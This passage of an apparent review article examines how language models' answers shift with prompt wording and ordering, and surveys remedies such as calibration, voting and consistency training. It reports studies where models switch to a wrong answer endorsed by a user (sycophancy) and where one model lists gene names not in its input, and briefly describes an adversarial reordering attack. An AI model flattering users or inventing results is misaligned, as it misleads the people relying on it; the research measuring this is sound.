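These results are little evidence of factual accuracy. Alkaeed reports in the conclusion that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95%, but these numbers closely match the share of valid replies. An accuracy of 98% would also be implausible for BioBERT, an older model that Alkaeed used without fine-tuning. A reply may also be very similar to the reference answer despite a serious error, such as an added or missing "not". Some of the synonyms were wrong too. In one example, "stethoscope", the instrument, replaced "auscultation",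 the act of listening to the body with it.

The study also tested variation within medicine. Its results are relevant to whether specialist training makes a model steadier, but not to whether prompts transfer, because it did not tune a prompt on general questions and then use it on medical ones.

### Biology

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on gene activity in lung cancer samples. In one test, each model had to choose the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of zero, and each model gave almost the same list every time.

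Two similar prompts nevertheless produced different lists in two of the three models. Riasat measured the overlap between lists A and B with the Jaccard index,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. For two lists of 20 genes, it translates directly into a number of shared genes.

| Model | Jaccard index between prompts | Shared genes out of 20 |
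|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |

However, the two prompts differed in what they asked for, not just in wording. One asked the model to use both the size of the change in gene activity and its statistical significance, while the other asked it to rank genes mainly by size and use significance only to break ties. Riasat acknowledges the difference in emphasis but still treats the result as sensitivity to wording.

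Gemini's list may have changed because the model followed the second prompt's instruction to rank by size. On an almost identical version of the first prompt, its list exactly matched a reference ranking that used significance alone. If it switched to ranking by size on the second prompt, and the two measures were unrelated, its lists for the two prompts would share about 20 × 20 / 127 ≈ 3 genes by chance, which is the number they shared.

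Claude's perfect agreement is not evidence of reliability either. In a separate ranking test, it gave 20 gene names in each run, and none of them were in the table.

### African languages

*AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested how easily seven open models abandon a right answer in six African languages. The models answered 100 multiple-choice questions in each language. After each right answer, a follow-up message in the same language endorsed a particular wrong option.

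Qwen3-8B correctly answered 48 of the questions in Twi, a language of Ghana. After the original follow-up, which endorsed a wrong option, it switched to that option in 34 cases (70.8%). After a paraphrase of the follow-up, it switched in only two (4.2%). A lower rate is better here. This was an extreme case for one model in one language, and several other models gave too few readable replies for a comparison. The native-speaker reviews that Awuni and colleagues describe covered other kinds of follow-up, so the paraphrase may have endorsed the wrong option less clearly.

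A second experiment kept the questions in the African languages but used English follow-ups. Each follow-up called the wrong option either possible or correct, and some also asked the model to check the question independently. Calling the option correct rather than possible made models choose it more often in all three phrasings, but the size of the increase varied with the wording (42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points). The table gives the average rates in per cent.

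| The user presents the wrong option as | Without a request to check | With a request to check |
|---|---|---|
| a possible answer | 54.1 | 26.8 |
| the correct answer | 74.7 | 67.0 |

The request to check lowered the error rate by 27 points when the user was tentative, but by only about eight when the user was confident. A developer who tested it only on tentative users would expect it to prevent far more errors with confident users than it does.

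The effect of calling the option correct also varied by model, from 9 points for Afrique-Llama-8B to 47 for Qwen3-8B. Training on African languages does not fully explain this, since the effect was 20 points for Lugha-Llama, which was also adapted to African languages, but 13 for the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Paraphrases that changed little

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, found no reliable effect of careful paraphrasing. Their questions ask what to deal with first, for example when it starts to rain on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour. A language model rewrote 285 of these questions, and two other models rejected any rewrite that seemed unnatural or changed the meaning. Four models then answered the remaining 262.

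The share of replies that put the person or animal first changed by −3.0 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, +2.1 for GLM 5.3 Flash, −1.1 for Kimi K3 and −5.6 for Jev 1.13. All the confidence intervals included zero. The results are good evidence against a large average shift for the first three models, but not for Jev, whose interval runs from −22 to +10 points. Li, Chen and colleagues compared only overall rates, so changes in individual decisions could have cancelled out. Their questions have no correct answer and all belong to one domain, so the result is evidence that the models are robust to paraphrase, but not that prompts transfer between factual domains.

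Alignment evaluations, which test for traits such as honesty, gave less consistent results. In a small exploratory test in mid-2026, researchers tried 26 variations of a few prompts on 14 models to measure honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy. For sycophancy, nearly every model's score changed more between variations than between repeats of the same prompt. The pattern was less clear for the other two traits. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, but that changes the request itself, not just its wording. Most other effects did not carry over from one model or evaluation to another, which is what the transfer argument would predict. But the test used only two or three starting prompts per trait and four runs per variation, so random noise could produce similar results.

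### Where the argument holds

The argument that a prompt may fail in a new domain is strongest when the prompt outperforms others because of the order of its examples, since their order contains no information about the task that could help elsewhere. The argument is weaker for instructions that explain how to do the task, which sometimes help a new model more than tuning for that model does.

A transferred prompt can lose its advantage without doing harm. The borrowed orderings performed like average ones, and most of the transferred chess prompts still beat the plain instruction. A developer who moves a prompt can therefore expect roughly ordinary performance, with some risk of worse.

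None of these experiments tuned a prompt for factual questions in one subject, such as history, and then used it unchanged in another, such as medicine. That such a prompt may fail in the new subject is a reasonable inference from tests on mathematics, chess and sentence classification.

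## Methods that reduce the sensitivity

To reduce the sensitivity, developers can choose a better prompt, correct the model's output, average over several prompts or retrain the model. Most of these methods do more to make answers consistent than to make them correct. The largest gains in accuracy occur on classification tasks and with older or smaller models, and methods that help there often do little to improve factual recall.

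### Choosing an ordering without labels

Lu and colleagues wanted to find a good ordering without using any labelled examples beyond the demonstrations. Bad orderings usually lead the model to give nearly every sentence the same label, so their method looks for orderings that produce a mix of labels.

1. List all 24 orderings.
2. After each ordering, let the model continue the pattern, so that it invents a new sentence with a label, such as another film review.
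3. Pool the invented sentences and discard their labels, which may be wrong.
4. Have the model label every sentence in the pool under each of the 24 orderings.
5. Score the orderings by the entropy of their labels and keep the four with the highest scores.

If pᵥ is the share of sentences that receive label v, then

entropy = −Σᵥ pᵥ · ln pᵥ

An ordering scores 0.69 if the model labels half the pool "positive" and half "negative", and 0.20 if the model labels 95% of it "negative". A second version of the score averages the entropy of the model's probabilities across sentences, which penalises orderings that make the model very confident about every sentence.

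The first version raised accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms across eleven classification datasets, and the second by 9.6%. On SST-2, the 1.5B version of GPT-2 rose from 66.8% to 81.8%, while the four orderings that were best on the test questions averaged 86.1%. Setting aside two of the four demonstrations as a development set gave only 71.4%.

GPT-3 175B gained much less. Its average over the eleven datasets rose from 80.6% to 81.7%, and two datasets account for most of that rise. The method helps little when a model seldom favours one label.

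The score also assumes that the labels are about equally common in real use. If 90% of a shop's reviews are positive, an ordering that labels them correctly will score worse than one that labels half of them negative. Open factual questions have no fixed list of labels for the method to count.

### Choosing an ordering with labelled questions

A developer with more labelled data can test different orderings. Li and colleagues sampled up to 128 orderings, measured each one's accuracy on a development set and used the most accurate one on 500 test questions. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orderings gave over 98% of the accuracy of the best ordering, which they identified from the test answers. Tasks with free-form answers needed 64 to 100 orderings to pass 95% by the same measure.

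These percentages sound better than they are, because an average ordering may already be close to the best. If the best ordering scores 80% and the average one 76%, the average ordering reaches 95% of the best accuracy without any search. A search that reaches 98% of the best accuracy scores 78.4%, a gain of 2.4 out of a possible 4 points. However, the best of 128 test scores is partly luck, so no search could be expected to match it.

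Results leveled off at about 250 development questions, but that number depends on the study's design. Li and colleagues averaged each ordering's accuracy over ten sets of demonstrations, so 250 questions produced 2,500 answers per ordering. With a single set, if two orderings differ in correctness on 20% of 250 questions, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from chance alone, which is larger than the typical effect of order in newer models.

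Testing 32 orderings on 250 questions requires 8,000 answers for each set of demonstrations. The developer does this only once per prompt, but has to repeat it for a new subject or model, because chosen orderings do not transfer reliably.

Predicting which wording will work would take less computation. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, each with nine rewordings. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, when asked whether a model could answer a given prompt, were right 47% to 52% of the time on TriviaQA. Llama answered yes to almost every prompt. A trained text classifier reached about 66%, but it may have learned to recognise easy questions more than good wordings. On HotpotQA, the best method was right 71% of the time, but the published rates imply that always predicting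 failure would have been right nearly 89%, because the models could answer so few of those questions.

### Correcting the output

Contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, leaves the prompt alone and corrects the model's bias towards certain answers. (It rebalances the probabilities of the answers, which is different from making stated confidence match accuracy.) The program first replaces the question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability c(v) that the model gives to each label v. A fair prompt would give every label the same probability. For a real question with label probabilities p(v), the program then chooses

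corrected answer = the label v with the highest p(v) / c(v)

Zhao and colleagues write this as softmax(Wp + b), where W is a diagonal matrix of the values 1/c(v) and b is zero. The softmax does not change which label scores highest.

In their example, the prompt contains one negative and one positive review, and GPT-3 rates "N/A" as 61.8% positive. Suppose it then rates a new review as 58% positive.

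| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the new review | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| Ratio | 0.94 | 1.10 |

The correction changes the answer from "positive" to "negative". With two labels, the method amounts to raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

The next table shows some of the results, in per cent, with standard deviations across different sets of demonstrations. TREC is a test of classifying questions by type, and LAMA is the fact-completion test.

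| Dataset | GPT-3 model | Demonstrations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 175B | 4 | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| SST-2 | 2.7B | 4 | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 79.9 ± 7.8 |
| TREC | 2.7B | 4 | 25.8 ± 11.5 | 38.6 ± 13.2 |
| LAMA | 2.7B | 4 | 35.8 ± 3.8 | 37.4 ± 3.4 |
| LAMA | 175B | none | 23.5 | 30.1 |
| LAMA | 175B | 4 | 62.0 ± 2.4 | 61.8 ± 2.9 |

Calibration greatly improved classification but barely affected factual recall once the prompt contained a few demonstrations. It can correct a bias toward the same answer on every question, but it cannot supply a fact the model doesn't know. For free-form answers, it corrects only the first token.

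Calibration usually made accuracy steadier, but not on TREC in the table. Lu and colleagues found that different orderings still gave very different results after calibration. Accuracy also depends somewhat on the choice of empty input. On SST-2 with one demonstration, calibrating with "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while calibrating with "the man." raised it to 79.4%. Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged over three empty inputs.

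The method adds very little computation because the extra runs are needed only once per prompt, not for every question. However, it requires the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

### Voting over orderings and wordings

Another approach is to ask the same question under several prompts and take the most common answer. If a model has probability p of being right under each of n prompts, independently, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, then for odd n

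chance that the vote is right = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k > n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of n. The table applies this to 100 imaginary questions and a vote over five prompts.

| Kind of question | Number | Chance of being right under one prompt | Expected right, one prompt | Expected right, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
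| Usually right | 20 | 70% | 14 | 16.7 |
| Usually wrong | 20 | 30% | 6 | 3.3 |
| Always wrong | 20 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 | 60 |

Voting removes random errors from the second group and random successes from the third, so accuracy stays at 60%, but the answers become more consistent. On an unstable question, two single prompts give the same answer 58% of the time, and two separate votes do so 73% of the time. Accuracy rises if the second group is larger than the third, or if the wrong answers differ from one another. For example, a correct name that appears in two of five replies wins if the other three replies each give a different name.

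Voting cannot correct an error that a model makes consistently across prompts. Llama 3 8B's error about Rosa Parks, for example, is consistent, so any vote would select it. In Chlon and colleagues' MMLU test, most errors occurred under every ordering, so voting over orderings could correct few of them.

Faghih and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On GSM8K, the majority vote was two to five points more accurate than the average paraphrase for all 13 models. GPT-4.1 rose from 89.7% to 93.6%, but it had scored 94.0% on the original wording, so voting mostly restored the accuracy lost through paraphrasing, perhaps partly by outvoting faulty paraphrases. On SimpleQA, only GPT-4.1 gained, from 37.4% to 38.4%, and GPT-4o fell from 17.4% to 16.3%.

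The SimpleQA figures may understate how much voting can help, because Faghih and colleagues counted votes for the grades "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted" instead of for the answers themselves. If three paraphrases produce the right name and five produce five different wrong names, their count gives "incorrect", but a vote on the names would choose the right one.

Voting over templates has also helped in classification. In *Mind Your Format* (2024), combining five templates raised the accuracy of every model tested on SST-2 with two demonstrations. Smaller combinations were less reliable because one poor template could lower accuracy.

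Voting over five prompts takes five times as many runs for every question. Voting over all orders makes the result independent of order, but even eight items would take 40,320 runs.

### Paraphrases as a measure of uncertainty

The share of votes for an answer can also serve as a confidence score. If eight out of ten paraphrases give the answer "1989", a program can report 80% confidence in that date. Sampling several answers to one wording gives a similar score but does not capture how much the answer changes with the wording.

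Averaging over paraphrases has helped in robotics. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that averaging a robot-control model's confidence over 20 rewordings of an instruction lowered its calibration error. More rewordings generally helped, and the benefit held for three ways of requesting them. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), averaging over paraphrases improved both the consistency and the accuracy of models that score a robot's actions.

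These models output numbers, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, which wrong names cannot do. For factual questions, the score, like other measures of agreement, fails to detect an error that appears under every paraphrase and gives it 100% confidence. With retrieval, answers may also disagree only because different wordings retrieved different documents.

### Having the model paraphrase the question

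Faghih and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, in which the model paraphrases a question several times and then answers it in the same reply. They report that this improved results for six of seven models on part of SimpleQA, and suggest that it helps models use knowledge they cannot always retrieve. The table shows the percentages before and after, and its last column is calculated from the others.

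| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45 → 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 19 → 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 | 9 → 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 | 21 → 16 |
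| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | 5 → 5 |

All six models that gave more right answers also declined fewer questions. Qwen3 8B attempted about 29 more questions in every hundred and got about one of them right, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. The method seems to have made these models more willing to guess, much as turning on long reasoning did for the smaller Qwen 3 models.

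GPT-4.1's results support the claim best, since it gained 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers. But even on 1,000 questions, that gain would be only two or three times its standard error. It could also come from the model writing more text before answering rather than from the paraphrases. GPT-4o was the only model that gave fewer right answers, but its wrong answers fell by even more, and it became more accurate on the questions it attempted.

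### Training a model to be consistent

The remaining methods change the model's weights. Xiang and colleagues gave a model the same ten demonstrations in several orders and trained it to reduce two differences. The first arises because, with causal attention, only the last demonstration can draw on all the others. A frozen copy of the model reads the demonstrations in reverse, so the one that comes first in the training prompt comes last in the copy's prompt. Training then pulls its hidden states in the first position towards those in the last. The second difference is between the hidden states h₁ to hₘ of the final token under m orderings, just before the model answers:

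consistency loss = Σᵢ (1 − cos(hᵢ, h̄))

Here h̄ is the average state, and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. The training needs no labels for the questions and adjusts only a small set of added weights.

The table covers tests with 20 orderings per question. The third column takes the questions that the model got right by majority vote and gives the share that it got wrong under at least one ordering. The last column gives the accuracy of the vote on all questions. All figures are in per cent.

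| Model | Task | Wrong under at least one ordering | Vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Sentiment in five grades | 56.6 → 15.9 | 50.1 → 51.8 |
| Llama 7B | Duplicate questions | 74.9 → 9.5 | 66.5 → 69.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | Duplicate questions | 45.2 → 20.5 | 74.6 → 74.0 |
| Llama 13B | Rounding numbers | 41.2 → 13.0 | 24.4 → 24.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | Next number in a sequence | 49.9 → 23.9 | 22.6 → 22.7 |

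Order sensitivity fell by half or more, with almost no loss of accuracy under voting, so a user who relies on a single ordering should get more right answers. But the sensitivity measure covers only questions that the vote gets right, which are less than a quarter of the questions on number sequences. The benefit also shrank with longer prompts: with 50 demonstrations, Llama 7B's order sensitivity on the sentiment task fell only from 64.3% to 38.5%.

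Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, focused on the worst-case ordering of demonstrations. They showed that an attacker can make Llama 3 fail nearly 80% of the time just by reordering them. Their method trains a second network to propose harmful orderings while the language model learns to answer correctly under them. They report gains of up to 40% when the prompt contains many more demonstrations than the model saw in training.

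To reduce sensitivity to paraphrasing, Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that the same option is still correct. Choi measured accuracy on three wordings of each question, with eight orders of the options, and took the standard deviation across wordings. The published score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation, converted here back into percentage points.

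| Model | General knowledge: accuracy (%) | Spread | Mathematics: accuracy (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

The spread fell in five of the six cases. Llama's answers in mathematics became more consistent but 5.3 points less accurate, so training for consistency can reduce accuracy. Llama's large improvement in consistency is also partly a product of the test. Choi kept only questions on which Llama had been inconsistent, so almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on them. The other two models are a fairer measure of the benefit, and their spread on general knowledge fell by at most two points.

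### Do these gains carry over to new tasks?

A method can work well on the kinds of question used in training and still fail on others. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) checked for this by training four models, from 0.6B to 8B parameters, on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 datasets from other tasks. They compared ordinary training on one template per dataset with several ways of mixing templates. They also tested two methods that add a training goal. PPCL penalises a model for giving different output probabilities under equivalent prompts, and CoIN makes the hidden states of equivalent prompts more similar.

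Using many templates helped, especially in small models. The simplest method, which uses only one template in each training step, raised the worst template's score for Llama 3.2 1B from 0.210 to 0.363 on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1. But every method left a gap between the best and worst templates equal to 40% to 57% of performance. On Llama 3.1 8B, several methods significantly lowered the worst template's score.

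PPCL and CoIN rarely did better than the simple approach. Both had their intended effect during training, but it mostly disappeared on new tasks. CoIN, for example, separated prompts with different meanings very well when the answer followed the prompt, but hardly at all when the prompt appeared alone. Putting all the templates for one example into the same training step did not work well either, because different templates pushed 57% to 64% of the weights in conflicting directions.

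This is a stricter test than those of Choi and of Xiang and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same datasets. It also explains why a large gain in one setting may not carry over to another. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* reports such a gain for a robot scoring model trained to give paraphrases equal scores. The size of the remaining gap is less certain, because word overlap can fall when a template changes the form of a reply. However, a second scoring method gave mostly similar comparisons between the training methods.

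### Designs that ignore order

Training makes a model less sensitive to order, but a change in its design can remove the sensitivity completely. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes two parts of existing models. First, it gives all the items in a set the same starting position. For example, if a question takes up positions 0 to 5, every answer option starts at position 6. Second, it blocks attention between items in the same set, while the rest of the prompt can attend to all of them. Without this block, the model could not determine which words belong together, so it could not distinguish "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great".

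Egressy and Stühmer prove that their modified models give the same output for every order of the items. They report that these models matched or beat ordinary ones on four multiple-choice tests, after retraining for one to four hours per test. The guarantee also requires calculations at higher precision, because computers round their sums and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

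The tests covered answer options, not demonstrations. The same design could apply to demonstrations, but the model would then process each one without information from the others. This may not matter for independent facts, but it could hurt when later examples build on earlier ones or when an example's position matters, as it did in one of Chlon and colleagues' tasks.

*MHA-RAG* (2025) reaches the same guarantee for demonstrations by turning them into vectors that replace their text in the prompt. Each demonstration k has a relevance score sₖ and a vector vₖ, and the model receives

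z = Σₖ αₖ · vₖ, where αₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Reordering the demonstrations only reorders the terms of the sum, so z stays the same.

One way for a model to ignore order would be to learn to put a shuffled prompt back into a standard order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a simplified model with causal attention cannot learn this, because earlier tokens receive no information from later ones. When the researchers removed that restriction, accuracy rose from chance level to nearly perfect. The proof covers only this method, so it does not show that causal models must be sensitive to order.

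All of these designs guarantee the same answer for every order, but that answer can still be wrong.

### Reporting results for many prompts

A benchmark score from one template can be misleading even if the model stays the same. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed averaging over many templates, but running MMLU's 15,908 questions under 100 templates takes about 1.6 million answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the spread of scores from about 2% of that number, the same number of answers as running two templates in full.

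It tests a balanced sample of template and question pairs, then fits a model borrowed from educational testing:

P(right answer to question j under template i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the quality of the template and βⱼ is the difficulty of the question. The fitted values fill in the untested pairs, which gives an estimated accuracy for each template. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reporting quantiles of these accuracies. The 5% quantile, a score that about 95% of templates reach, represents the accuracy of a user who knows little about prompting. The median represents typical performance, and the 95% quantile represents what an expert might achieve. Adding templates tends to widen the range between the best and worst templates, but not the range between these quantiles.

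The results depend on which templates are in the pool. If a language model wrote them all, the 5% quantile may overestimate accuracy for real users, who make typos. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, typos lowered accuracy much more than paraphrases did.

The formula also gives each template a single quality value, θ, so a better template raises the chance of a right answer on every question. An increase of 1 in θ lifts a 50% chance to 73% and a 73% chance to 88%. The formula cannot represent a template that helps on some questions and hurts on others, even though such a template can change individual answers while leaving the average the same. PromptEval can estimate how much average accuracy varies, but finding out how many answers change still requires asking the same questions under several prompts. Faghih and colleagues' measures show this through the share of questions answered correctly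 at least once and the share answered correctly every time, reported with the number of paraphrases.
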